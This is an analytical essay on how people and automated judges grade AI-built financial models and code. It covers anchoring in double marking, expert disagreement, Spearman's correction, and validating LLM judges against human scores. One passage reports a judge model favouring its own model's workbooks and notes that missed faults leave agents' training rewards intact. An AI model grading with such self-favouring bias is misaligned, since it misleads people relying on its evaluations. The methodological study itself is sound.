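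Some of the rejections may have causes other than personal differences. The maintainers reviewed old changes without the usual automated checks, and projects' standards can change over time. The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty.

The AI company Cognition uses each project's own standards in its benchmark, which it describes in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means in their own project. Cognition acknowledges that grading with rubrics is subjective and describes several rounds of calibration and review to make it more consistent.

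Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter requirements for design and thoroughness than its predecessor. A solution that fails a blocking criterion gets zero. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The scores show that strong models still often fall short of what maintainers require, but the tasks changed along with the standards, so the drops don't isolate the effect of stricter grading.

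### Is it only a matter of taste?

Many of the faults in this section are more than matters of taste, so an audit can't safely ignore them even if the numbers are right. A workbook is faulty if the profit doesn't change when the interest rate rises, if a total leaves out Diana, if a formula adds up the wrong quarters, or if nobody can extend its ten-year horizon without rebuilding the timeline. A grader who gives full marks despite one of these faults has usually missed something.

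Other disagreements really are about convention. Whether costs appear as negatives doesn't affect the results as long as the workbook is consistent. An audit can settle such questions in advance. Poeltl and colleagues gave every agent a set of house standards, so their judge could check whether a workbook followed the rules instead of deciding which rules were best.

The rubric's weights also reflect a view about how much each kind of fault matters. Formatting has 36 criteria, more than any other category, but they carry only 9.5% of the weight. The 29 criteria for formulas, error checks and flexibility carry 31.5%. Other experts might choose different weights, and the weights don't show which criteria graders disagree about most.

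Some judgements fall between a testable fault and a convention. Changing the inputs can't settle whether a formula is too long to read comfortably, and experienced people can reasonably differ. Schnappinger and colleagues define maintainability as the estimated effort of maintaining the code in future, which makes a rating partly a prediction and not just a preference. They suggest comparing the ratings with the effort that people actually need. One could check spreadsheet ratings the same way, by timing how long a colleague takes to understand or update each spreadsheet.

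Krumdick and colleagues published no examples of the criteria on which their graders and expert disagreed. If the graders mostly missed faults that the expert found, their scores for construction were too high. If the two sides mostly followed different conventions, neither was necessarily wrong.

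## Does agreement with one lead expert show that the scores are right?

When an audit uses a lead expert's scores as the standard, every difference from them counts as the grader's mistake. If the expert takes points off for a fixed timeline and a grader doesn't, the grader is wrong by definition. That is fair only if the expert's scores are a good guide to the right ones. A high correlation doesn't show that they are, because it would be just as high if the expert and the graders made the same mistakes. If either saw the other's marks, the correlation doesn't measure independent agreement either.

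### When the second marker sees the first marks

Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, measured how much seeing the first examiner's marks affects re-marking. The study used 200 papers from each of two British school exams, English and Classical Greek. Two senior examiners in each subject re-marked half of the papers from clean copies and the other half with the first examiner's marks and comments still on the page.

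| Exam | First marks visible? | Correlation with first marks | Identical marks | Average size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (out of 40) | No | 0.66 | 3% | 5.6 |
| English (out of 40) | Yes | 0.93 | 36% | 1.8 |
| Classical Greek (out of 60) | No | 0.96 | 17% | 2.0 |
| Classical Greek (out of 60) | Yes | 0.99 | 50% | 0.7 |

Showing the senior examiners the first marks also hid how much higher they would otherwise have marked. The two senior English examiners gave an average of 3.2 marks more than the first examiners on clean copies, but only 0.7 more when they could see the first marks.

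Vidal Rodeiro offers two explanations. The senior examiners may have been unable to ignore the earlier marks, or the comments may have pointed out things they would otherwise have missed. In the second case, the comments may well have improved their marks, but those marks still aren't independent evidence that the first marks were right.

We can't tell from the size of FrontierFinance's 0.965 correlation whether the lead expert had seen the graders' scorecards. The Greek examiners reached 0.96 without seeing any marks, probably because most questions asked for a specified answer. The English examiners, who had to judge the quality of writing, came close to 0.96 only when they could see the first marks.

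Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, reports a similar result from 100 English papers. A senior examiner who could see two assistants' marks gave marks that correlated with theirs at 0.92 and 0.96. Another senior examiner, who marked clean copies, had an average correlation of only 0.71 with a different group of assistants. Seeing the marks probably explains only part of the difference, since the first senior examiner also agreed fairly well with the other assistants in that group.

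Exam boards avoid the problem when they monitor markers. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes how senior examiners mark a few papers in advance, which the board then mixes into each marker's pile. The marker doesn't know which papers they are or what marks the senior examiners gave. Agreement then shows that the marker has learned the senior examiners' standard, which is the purpose of training, but it doesn't show that the standard is good.

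### Correcting labels or starting afresh

People who label text for language software can likewise start from scratch or correct a program's labels, which is faster. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1993 experiment in which annotators marked each word as a noun, verb and so on. They agreed on 92.8% of words when they started from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output.

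Berzak and colleagues tested whether such agreement means better labels by having five trained students analyse the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student started from scratch and another reviewed the result, while two more each corrected the output of a different program. Both programs got about 82% of words right when scored against the version made from scratch, but 89% and 88% when each was scored against the corrected version of its own output. The second scores were higher because the students had left in some of the programs' mistakes, or at least some choices they wouldn't have made themselves.

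The fifth student then compared the versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. These judges preferred the version made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the program and the type of label.

The same study has a closer parallel to an analyst who checks scorecards. Students who reviewed another student's analysis left 94.8% of words unchanged, while two students who analysed sentences independently agreed on only 88.3%. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from learners' essays and the second from newspaper articles.

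Correcting existing labels doesn't always produce worse ones than labeling from scratch. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) found that correcting raised agreement without harming accuracy, and that starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five people labeled each quotation, and all five agreed significantly more often when an AI model's suggestions were already selected. So correcting existing scores can be an efficient way to produce good ones, but it is a poor way to measure how well people agree independently.

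### A different view or random error?

The FrontierFinance graders correlated more strongly with one another (0.986) than with the expert (0.965). They may have shared a view of the workbooks that the expert didn't, or the expert's scores may have contained more random error, such as a missed formula or a harsher mark at the end of a long day.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula that estimates what a correlation would be without random error:

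$$\rho = \frac{r_{ge}}{\sqrt{r_{gg}\,r_{ee}}}$$

Here $r_{ge}$ is the correlation between a grader's scores and the expert's, $r_{gg}$ is the correlation between two graders' scores, and $r_{ee}$ is the correlation between the expert's scores and those the same expert would give in a second, independent grading. The result, $\rho$, estimates how closely the graders' shared view follows the expert's settled view.

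If the expert is perfectly self-consistent, $r_{ee}$ is 1 and

$$\rho = \frac{0.965}{\sqrt{0.986}} \approx 0.972$$

The square of 0.972 is about 0.944, so the expert's view doesn't account for about 5.6% of the variance in the graders' shared view. With a standard deviation of 13 points, as in the published scores for AI-built workbooks, this unexplained variance amounts to a typical difference of about 3 points per workbook.

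But if $r_{ee}$ is about 0.944, then $\rho$ is 1, which means the graders and the expert rank and space the workbooks identically apart from random error.

Krumdick and colleagues report no second grading by the expert, so their two correlations can't separate these cases. The expert's grading is probably somewhat inconsistent. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports that annotators labelled 50 specialist texts twice, and the same annotator's labels differed between the two rounds. That was a different task, so it doesn't tell us how consistent a financial modeller would be.

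The calculation also assumes that both correlations compare individual people's scores for the same workbooks. If the researchers correlated the expert's scores with the average of two graders' scores, the 5.6% rises to 6.2%, because an average contains less random error.

The formula also assumes that each person's random errors are independent of everyone else's. If the graders discussed their marks, some of their errors were shared, and 0.986 overstates their reliability. With a true reliability of 0.95, the unexplained share would be only about 2%. If the expert saw the graders' marks, 0.965 is too high, and the real difference of view is larger than calculated. If both correlations rest on 20 workbook totals, their 95% intervals overlap, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

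### What a second expert can reveal

Fearnley's exam data contain the same pattern, but with two senior examiners in each subject. In English, the average marks of two panels of assistants correlated at 0.98, while the first panel's average correlated with the senior examiners' marks at only 0.93 and 0.92. These lower correlations don't necessarily mean that senior examiners see something in an essay that assistants don't.

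However, the two senior examiners correlated with each other at only 0.86. Using 0.86 as their reliability and 0.98 as the panel's, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho \approx \frac{0.925}{\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.86}} \approx 1.01$$

Rounding and sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. In Business Studies, where the two senior examiners correlated at 0.77, the estimate is about 1.00. So there is no sign that the senior examiners shared a view of how the papers ranked that differed from the assistants' view. Each senior examiner differed from the panel individually, through random error or personal preference. These estimates are rough, partly because one senior examiner in each subject had seen two assistants' marks.

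The senior examiners were still stricter than the two panels. In Business Studies, they gave averages of 22.8 and 23.2 out of 55, while the panels gave 25.6 and 28.2. Spearman's formula can't detect this, because it starts from correlations.

Which average is right depends on how the "true" mark is defined. The exam system Fearnley describes treats the senior examiner's standard as correct. Other researchers defined the true mark as the average that a very large number of markers would give. Fearnley tried six versions of the true mark, based on senior examiners, panels and combinations of them, and found no consensus.

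Even a second expert can't expose a mistake that everyone makes. If nobody, including the expert, looks for hidden rows, everyone will give too many points to workbooks that have them. Suppose real quality accounts for 80% of the variance in each person's scores, shared error for 16.5%, and individual random error for 3.5%. Any two people's scores then correlate at 0.965, and Spearman's formula gives 1. Yet each person's scores correlate with real quality at only $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$.

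### Professionals graded against one another

How well one expert can stand in for the rest depends on how much experts agree. Lu and colleagues tested this for GAUGE, using valuation models that practising analysts had built for commercial work. For 65 companies, they had two or three independently built models. They graded one model of each company using another as the answer key.

The comparison covered nine quantities, such as next year's revenue and the value of a share. An answer counted as correct if it was close enough to the key, for example within 5% for revenue or 10% for the share price. The score was the fraction of correct answers. Lu and colleagues analysed 108 comparisons in which both models gave at least three of the quantities.

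The median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of the scores were below 0.70. When the researchers made every tolerance four times as wide, the median rose to 0.80, but a third of the scores were still below 0.70.

Agreement depended on the quantity:

| Quantity | Agree at standard tolerance | Agree at triple tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate (the return on safe government debt) | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
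| Equity risk premium (the extra return shareholders expect) | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Beta (how strongly the share moves with the market) | 27% | 67% |
| Growth after the forecast period | 27% | 47% |
| Value of a share | 24% | 53% |
| Cost of capital (the return that lenders and shareholders require overall) | 13% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts agree most on what they can observe and least on what they have to judge. The risk-free rate, which anyone can look up, comes first in both columns. The rest of the ranking is less certain because it depends on the tolerances. The cost of capital comes last with a tolerance of half a percentage point, but at triple the tolerance it ranks above both long-term growth and the share value.

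The disagreements are large enough to matter. Two analysts' estimates of the same company's cost of capital typically differed by 1.47 percentage points. Suppose a company will pay its investors $100 million next year, and the payment will grow by 2.5% a year forever. At a cost of capital of 8%, the company is worth $100 million / 0.055, or about $1,818 million. At 9.47%, it is worth about $1,435 million, which is 21% less.

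Reasonable disagreement between experts doesn't explain all of this, because the models also differed in date, purpose and quality, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. But even among models built from the same year's accounts, the median score was 0.33, and none of 14 comparisons of share values agreed within 10%. The sample is also smaller than it sounds, because each pair of models appears twice, once with each model as the key.

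A single analyst's estimates are a poor standard for judging estimates of quantities such as the cost of capital. Across companies, the rank correlation between two analysts' estimates of the cost of capital was 0.38. AI agents' estimates correlated with a professional's at 0.36 to 0.42. Someone who treated that professional's estimates as correct might call the agents' results weak, but another professional would have done about as well.

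### Builders and graders

The GAUGE comparison measures disagreement between people who build models, not between people who grade them. One analyst may choose a cost of capital of 8% and another 9.5%. A grader judging whether each analyst justified the choice can give both full marks, and a second grader can easily agree.

Lu and colleagues also had three experts independently grade 460 cases, each a single criterion that required judgement. The experts agreed on 89.4% of them, with a weighted kappa of 0.85. They had a written description of what earned 0, 1 or 2, so they didn't have to decide what they would have done themselves. This shows that experts who would build different models can still apply the same rubric consistently.

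The median of 0.33 therefore doesn't undermine FrontierFinance's correlations, but it becomes a problem if graders mark work down for differing from one expert's model. Every FrontierFinance task has a reference model that experts built and checked, and Krumdick and colleagues don't say whether the graders consulted it. Comparing a workbook with the reference is harmless where the filings determine the answer. But in the Electronic Arts task, builders must use their own judgement for the forecast and explain it. If every grader took points off for a sensible forecast that differed from the reference, the graders would agree with one another even though their scores were too low.

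### Is disagreement error or information?

One view is that disagreement between experts is mostly error, and that an audit should remove it through training and by having someone settle disputes. The best argument for this is that experts make many plain mistakes. Berzak and colleagues cite a 2008 study of grammatical labelling by Sampson and Babarczy, which found that mistakes were the main source of disagreement even between highly expert annotators. In Berzak and colleagues' own data, agreement rose from 88.3% to 90.3% after a different person checked each annotator's work. Neither checker saw the other set of labels, so the two sets stayed independent.

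Vidal Rodeiro cites the argument that the further apart two marks are, the more likely it is that one marker has seen something the other hasn't. On this view, if one grader finds a hidden block of calculations and another misses it, the average of their scores is wrong, and someone should look at the workbook again. In the Classical Greek exam, the principal examiner settled 16 large disagreements, and only four of the final marks equalled the average of the two earlier ones.

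The other view, which Barbara Plank defends in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), is that some disagreement is worth keeping. Plank argues that people often label the same item differently because more than one answer is plausible, and that reducing their labels to a single "correct" one throws away information. Suppose half of the competent reviewers in a manual audit find a workbook easy to follow and half don't. Reporting that split describes the workbook better than either verdict alone, because a verdict of "easy" from the lead expert would hide the fact that many colleagues will struggle with it.

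Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1949 study by Wiseman, who combined the independent marks of four examiners without expecting them to agree. Wiseman reported reliabilities of up to 0.946 for the combined marks, though later researchers questioned that figure. According to Fearnley, Cox objected in 1968 that the average of many markers' scores can be very stable without being valid. Pilliner replied that this is a problem only when each marker is highly self-consistent but agrees poorly with the others, because the average then combines different opinions about what makes a good essay.

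Each view suits some criteria better than others, depending on what could settle a dispute:

| Criterion | What could settle a dispute | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Past revenue matches the filings | The filings | As error |
| Profit responds to the interest rate | Changing the rate | As error |
| The cost of capital is reasonable | The builder's reasons and the range that professionals use | As information, unless a value is far outside the range |
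| Another person could easily follow the formulas | Partly, a trial with a colleague | Mostly as information |

GAUGE's rubric allows for disagreement about numbers by accepting a range of values for the cost of capital. The range is based on the reference analyst's estimate, the usual differences between analysts and the values common in the industry. When the researchers tested companies they had not used to set the industry ranges, the ranges included 81% of the professionals' real values and excluded 66% of values deliberately shifted by twice the typical disagreement. Lu and colleagues note that a value inside a range is one that professionals use, but is not necessarily correct.

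### Making a rule instead

Written rules, like the house standards in MBABench-2.0, give some questions of judgement a correct answer. In GAUGE, analysts' tax rates matched in only 32% of comparisons. FrontierFinance's Electronic Arts task sets the tax rate at 25%, so any other rate is a mistake. It also fixes a benchmark interest rate of 3.7% for the whole forecast and requires blue text for typed inputs, black for formulas and green for links between sections.

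Such rules strongly counter the claim that construction quality is too subjective to grade, but they can't cover everything. The Electronic Arts task requires every calculated cell to trace back to a labelled input, but a chain of cells can meet that requirement and still be tedious to follow. Rules can also remove the judgement that an audit is meant to test. A fixed tax rate makes grading easier, but graders then can't tell whether the workbook's builder could have chosen a sensible one.

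Agreement about whether a rule was followed also doesn't show that the rule is a good one. The Electronic Arts task requires the whole model to be on a single sheet, which graders can check in seconds and will almost never disagree about. Their agreement doesn't show whether one long sheet is easier to check than several shorter ones.

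## What happens when audited scores are used to validate an automated judge?

A manual audit is too slow to cover every task and every new AI system, so researchers often use it to validate an automated judge. People grade a sample, the researchers report that these graders agree with each other, and the judge grades the same sample. If its scores are close enough to the human ones, it grades everything else. In FrontierFinance, people graded the work of two AI systems on ten tasks, and a judge then graded four systems on all 25 tasks.

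In this procedure the human scores become the judge's answer key, as the lead expert's scores were for the graders.

### How a blind spot reaches the judge

Suppose none of the graders looks for hidden rows. One candidate judge finds such rows and deducts ten points for them, and another never looks. The second judge matches the human scores better, so the researchers choose it. The graders' high agreement doesn't reveal the error because they all missed the same rows.

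An offset in the graders' scores can pass to the judge. If the graders all give five points too many and the researchers adjust the judge until its average matches theirs, the judge will also give five points too many on average.

A judge can also correlate highly with people's totals without checking construction at all. In the earlier example, accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 20 and construction scores had one of 3.8. A judge that copies the people's accuracy scores and gives every workbook the same construction score has a correlation of $20/\sqrt{20^2+3.8^2} \approx 0.98$ with their totals.

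Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested automated judges against human verdicts on 24 pieces of AI-produced work from BankerToolBench. Two bankers independently decided whether each of 2,464 criteria was met, and a senior reviewer then settled the final verdicts. AutoRubric, a judge that can't open the files it grades and reads only the log of the AI agent's steps, matched 88.9% of the final verdicts. The researchers' own judge, Gandalf, which opens the files and can run code on them, matched 90.8%.

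The log includes the code an agent used to write its formulas, so AutoRubric had some evidence about construction. But on accounting logic, such as whether signs are right and balances hold, AutoRubric was wrong 16.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Gandalf. These criteria made up less than 5% of the total, so the difference hardly affects the overall figures.

Experts' preferences can contain blind spots too. Lau and colleagues asked bankers to compare pairs of AI deliverables without knowing which model had produced them. Many of the bankers later acknowledged that they had missed critical checks, such as whether key values were formulas or hard-coded. A judge tuned to reproduce their preferences could learn to ignore hard-coded values, whereas a rubric with a criterion on hard-coding would at least instruct the judge to check for them.

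A judge may apply a rubric accurately and still miss false claims that the rubric doesn't cover. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 230 financial requests. On criteria that award points, its judge matched the experts' settled verdicts 87.1% of the time, about as often as the experts matched each other (86.4%). But the rubrics didn't test every factual claim in an answer. When the researchers added a check of individual claims, the leading system lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth place. Where the two methods ordered a pair of answers differently, experts sided with the scores that included the claim check in 66.1% of cases and with the rubric-only scores in 19.9%.

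### The judge in FrontierFinance

Krumdick and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their judge and gave it tools to read Excel files and look up company filings. Without the rubric, the judge had only a general scale from 0 to 100, written by someone with no financial expertise, and its scores had a correlation of 0.204 with the human scores. When the judge received the rubric, one category at a time, the correlation rose to 0.627.

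That is a large improvement, but 0.627 is still modest. Its square is 0.39, so a linear fit to the judge's scores explains 39% of the variance in the human scores. If the correlation is based on scores for the 20 AI-built workbooks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.84.

Even with the rubric, the judge scored AI-built workbooks higher than people did. The published averages don't show by how much, because the human averages cover ten tasks and the judge's cover 25. The gap between the averages reflects both the judge's leniency and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks.

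The human scores for these workbooks came from the annotators, and it is unknown how far their scores differ systematically from an experienced modeller's. If the annotators overlooked faults in construction, the judge was even more lenient than it appeared. The faults the judge missed may also have been mainly in construction, but this is a guess, because Krumdick and colleagues compare its scores with the human ones by type of financial model, not by rubric category.

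Krumdick and colleagues also found evidence that the judge favoured Sonnet 4.6's own workbooks, so they left those workbooks out of one analysis. The judge couldn't have picked up this bias from the graders, and the correlation of 0.627 couldn't have revealed it, because people had graded none of Sonnet 4.6's workbooks.

### Checking verdicts one criterion at a time

Comparing the judge's verdict with a person's on each criterion shows more than comparing total scores. BankerToolBench (Lau et al.) reports that its judge, an earlier use of Gandalf, was 88.2% accurate against bankers' verdicts, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76. The bankers agreed with one another on 84.6% of verdicts.

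A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the criteria the work meets. In Dücker and colleagues' data, the work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that passed everything would be 66.3% accurate and never find a fault. They therefore focus on how well a judge identifies unmet criteria.

Error rates also varied by the kind of check. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of criteria that compare a number with its source, but on 15.4% of those that trace a value between sheets or files, which is an important part of checking how a workbook is built. Tracing is difficult partly because formulas and links between files can disappear when software converts a workbook to plain text for a judge.

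Poeltl and colleagues had experts check the MBABench-2.0 judge on 12 workbooks, which gave 1,152 verdicts. The judge was right on 96.4% of them. It raised a false alarm on 1.82% of the criteria that the experts considered satisfied and missed 11.1% of the faults that they found. These rates imply roughly the following counts:

| | Judge reports a fault | Judge reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Experts found a fault | 192 | 24 |
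| Experts found no fault | 17 | 919 |

A judge that passed everything would have been right on 936 of the 1,152 verdicts, or 81%. The 96.4% is much better, but it still leaves about two missed faults per workbook.

### Why missed faults matter

Missed faults do more harm than you would expect from an accuracy of 96.4%, partly because they are hard to correct later. A person who reviews the judge's list of faults can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a missed fault. Some developers also use judges' scores as rewards when they train AI agents, and a fault that the judge misses doesn't lower the agent's reward.

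Missed faults also flatter bad work more than good work. If a workbook has $F$ faults among 96 criteria, the average number per workbook in this check, the judge will on average report

$$0.889F + 0.018\,(96-F)$$

For a weak workbook with 40 real faults, the reported total is about 37, which makes the workbook look slightly better than it is. For a strong one with five, the total is about six, because false alarms outnumber missed faults, so it looks slightly worse. Pearson's r doesn't detect this because it is a difference in slope.

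A few missed faults can also change whether a workbook passes. If a workbook has two violations at the highest level of importance, one more than MBABench-2.0 allows, and the judge has an 11.1% chance of missing each, the judge catches both 79% of the time ($0.889^2$). Ignoring false alarms, the workbook has about a one-in-five chance of passing that part of the rule.

Poeltl and colleagues describe their pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks, partly for this reason. They also made the rule lenient so that false alarms would rarely fail a perfect workbook, which by their calculation passes 94.6% of the time. The best agent's pass rate of 16% may therefore include workbooks that an expert would reject.

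The judge did better on faults that Poeltl and colleagues had planted. For each of 109 criteria, they prepared one clean example and one with a deliberate violation, and ran the judge three times on each. It missed 3.4% of the violations, less than a third of its miss rate on real workbooks. The planted violations were unambiguous, and real faults are often less clear-cut.

Even the 11.1% depends on what the experts noticed. If the experts and the judge both overlooked a block of hidden rows, the judge's pass counts as correct. If only the judge found the rows, its finding counts as a false alarm.

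### Agreement about systems and agreement about single answers

Researchers often validate an automated judge by comparing its average score for each AI system with the average human score. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *FindLink*, using 24 questions about research on gastrointestinal cancer. Three people and an automated judge scored 12 systems' answers to these questions on a scale from 0 to 5. Across the 12 system averages, the correlation (r) between human and automated scores was 0.958.

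Yet people gave one system, Hunyuan-7B, an average of 3.48, which placed it fifth of the 12 systems and well above Gemini 3.5 Flash at 2.30. The judge gave both systems 2.25. Disagreement among the people can't explain this, since their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.997 for absolute agreement.

The scoring rules might explain some of the difference. Wei and colleagues told the judge that a serious error, such as an unsupported central claim, should normally limit an answer to 2 points. The human score averaged several criteria, and serious errors were recorded in a separate label that didn't affect it.

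Three weak systems that both sides scored at about 1 or lower also raise the correlation considerably. Without them, r across the remaining nine averages falls to about 0.83.

Hunyuan-7B's scores are averages over 24 answers, and agreement on single answers can be much worse than agreement on averages. Suppose the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 1.4, about as in *FindLink*. Within each system, suppose the judge's and the people's scores for single answers each vary with a standard deviation of 1 and are completely unrelated. Then

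$$r_{\text{averages}} = \frac{1.4^2}{1.4^2+1/24} \approx 0.98 \qquad r_{\text{all answers}} = \frac{1.4^2}{1.4^2+1} \approx 0.66$$

Within any one system, r is zero. This judge would rank the systems almost perfectly, but a user couldn't use its scores to decide which of a system's answers to trust.

In BankerToolBench, rubric scores matched bankers' preferences more often when the two systems being compared were further apart. Bankers preferred the deliverable with the higher rubric score in 97.8% of cases for GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, whose scores usually differed widely, and in 75.9% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were closer. Both percentages exclude ties.

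Two judges that rank systems identically can still differ in strictness. Poeltl and colleagues regraded 303 workbooks from three agents with a judge built on Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger and more expensive model than their usual GPT-5.6 Sol. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.901 and ranked the agents in the same order, but the Fable judge's scores were 1.91 points lower on average. Poeltl and colleagues had noticed in earlier tests that stronger models tended to flag more violations. If the extra violations are real, the usual judge's scores are slightly too high.

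### Does human agreement set a ceiling?

Researchers often argue that a judge is good enough once it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Lau and colleagues describe their judge as on par with bankers in this sense. Researchers who argue this way treat human agreement as a ceiling, on the grounds that no judge can agree with both people when they contradict each other.

Random error in human scores limits how well a judge can match them. If two equally reliable graders' scores correlate at $r_{gg}$ and their errors are independent, a perfect judge would correlate with either grader at $\sqrt{r_{gg}}$, which is higher than the correlation between the graders. For example, if the graders correlate at 0.64, a perfect judge would correlate with each at 0.8.

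This formula helps identify weak judges. In FrontierFinance, the graders' scores correlated at 0.986. If their errors were independent, a judge's scores could correlate with the human scores at up to about 0.99, so random error in the human scores can't explain why the judge reached only 0.627.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports a more extreme case. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Two AI models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times. LLaMA gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. LLaMA was more consistent but less accurate. Its correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, and its scores were 23.0 points too high on average. Qwen's correlation was also low, at 0.340, and its scores were 9.5 points too high. Both models are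 old and small, so the figures don't describe current judges, but repeating the same score isn't evidence of accuracy for a newer model either.

Whether a judge is "as good as people" at yes-or-no verdicts depends on what it is compared with. If two bankers are each right 91.6% of the time and err independently, they will agree on about 84.6% of verdicts, which matches the agreement rate in BankerToolBench. A judge that agrees with one of those bankers 88.2% of the time, and also errs independently, must be right about 96% of the time, more often than either banker. It would be less accurate than both if the 88.2% measured its agreement with the correct verdicts instead.

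In the data from Dücker and colleagues, the two bankers agreed with each other on 92.1% of criteria, and Gandalf matched the final verdicts on 90.8%. If the senior reviewer had only settled disagreements, siding with one banker each time, the average banker would have matched the final verdicts on 96%, and Gandalf would have made more than twice as many errors as a banker. This comparison somewhat favours the bankers, because their own verdicts helped determine the final ones. It also assumes that the reviewer never overruled both bankers, which the reviewer could do.

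The ceiling argument fails if the graders share an error. In the previous section's shared-error example, any two graders' scores correlate at 0.965, but a judge that measured real quality perfectly would correlate with each grader at only 0.89. A judge that also copied the shared error would reach $\sqrt{0.965} \approx 0.98$, so a researcher who chose between the two by correlation would choose the less accurate one.

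People with less expertise than the task requires are especially likely to share errors, and a judge can sometimes outperform them. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from automated judges and non-experts with experts' scores for essays and answers about biology. The best judge did as well as the non-experts and sometimes better, although the human comparison was only a small pilot. The researchers advise checking a judge against experts in the field before using it. If the non-experts' scores had been the standard, the judge would have been penalized whenever it was right and they were wrong.

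## How can an audit be designed so that hidden disagreement shows?

Suppose a team wants to audit 30 financial workbooks, ten built by people and 20 by AI, with three primary graders and two experts. It could proceed as follows:

1. An assistant who won't grade anything gives the files neutral names, removes the author details that Excel stores in them, and shuffles their order.
2. All five scorers practise on a few other workbooks and agree on what each level of the rubric means.
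3. Each grader scores all 30 workbooks alone.
4. Each expert scores the same 15 workbooks, five by people and ten by AI, which the assistant picks at random. The experts start from a blank rubric and see nobody else's marks.
5. A month later, all five regrade three workbooks each without looking at their old marks.
6. The assistant locks a copy of every scorecard.
7. The team meets to settle disagreements and records the final scores in a separate file.

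Graders may still guess who built a workbook. Poeltl and colleagues found that their top-ranked agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, fills even small models with thousands of inactive rows or columns, which graders could learn to recognise. The team can ask graders to guess who built each workbook, then report the share of correct guesses. Someone who always guesses "AI" will be right two-thirds of the time here, so a 67% success rate wouldn't mean that graders could tell AI workbooks from human ones.

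Because every grader scores both kinds of workbook, the team can calculate the gap between people and AI separately for each grader, and a grader's general strictness cancels out. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports its results this way. Four raters scored simulated consultations by AI and by people without knowing which was which. All four rated the AI higher, but they disagreed considerably about the margin, which ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points. The AI stayed ahead whichever rater the researchers left out.

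The experts work from blank rubrics because, as the British exam studies found, people who can see earlier marks tend to stay close to them. Regrading shows how much of a disagreement is random. If an expert gives a workbook 12 for maintainability in March and 17 in April, a grader's 15 is hardly evidence of a different view. The experts have to regrade before the meeting, since discussion could change their minds.

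### What to report

The invented results below compare the graders' average with the experts' average on the 15 workbooks both groups scored, before anyone applies a gate. A positive difference means the graders gave higher scores.

| Part of the rubric | Maximum points | Mean difference (95% interval) | r | Lin's coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures and sources | 60 | −1.0 (−2.3 to 0.3) | 0.98 | 0.98 (0.93 to 0.99) |
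| Verifiability | 20 | −1.5 (−2.4 to −0.6) | 0.85 | 0.76 (0.47 to 0.90) |
| Maintainability | 20 | +3.0 (1.6 to 4.4) | 0.20 | 0.09 (−0.16 to 0.34) |
| Total | 100 | +0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) | 0.95 | 0.95 (0.86 to 0.98) |

The graders gave 3 points out of 20 more than the experts for maintainability, and hardly agreed with them about which workbooks were easier to maintain. Neither disagreement shows in the total scores, which have a correlation of 0.95 and a mean difference of half a point. The extra points don't show because the graders were stricter about everything else. The different ordering doesn't show because maintainability scores vary little, with a standard deviation of 2 points compared with 12 for figures and sources.

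Agreement on maintainability is poor even at the top of its interval. The interval for verifiability runs from weak to good agreement, so the team would need more than 15 shared workbooks to tell how well the graders agree on it.

The team should also calculate the mean difference between the graders' and experts' scores separately for the people's workbooks and the AI's. Suppose the graders scored maintainability 1 point higher than the experts did on the people's five workbooks and 4 points higher on the AI's ten. The mean difference across all fifteen would be 3 points. The graders' scores would also understate the people's lead in maintainability by 3 points, because they raised the AI's scores by 4 points and the people's by only 1.

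Readers also need the same statistics between graders and between the two experts. If the experts agree closely with each other about maintainability but not with the graders, the graders are probably missing something. If the experts disagree with each other as much as with the graders, the criterion may be unclear or a matter of opinion.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI responses about mental health, shows why an audit needs agreement figures for each criterion as well as a pooled one. Across three experts' ratings, the single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.269 overall but only 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which matter directly for safety. The researchers found that the experts followed different clinical principles, so their disagreement was at least partly systematic.

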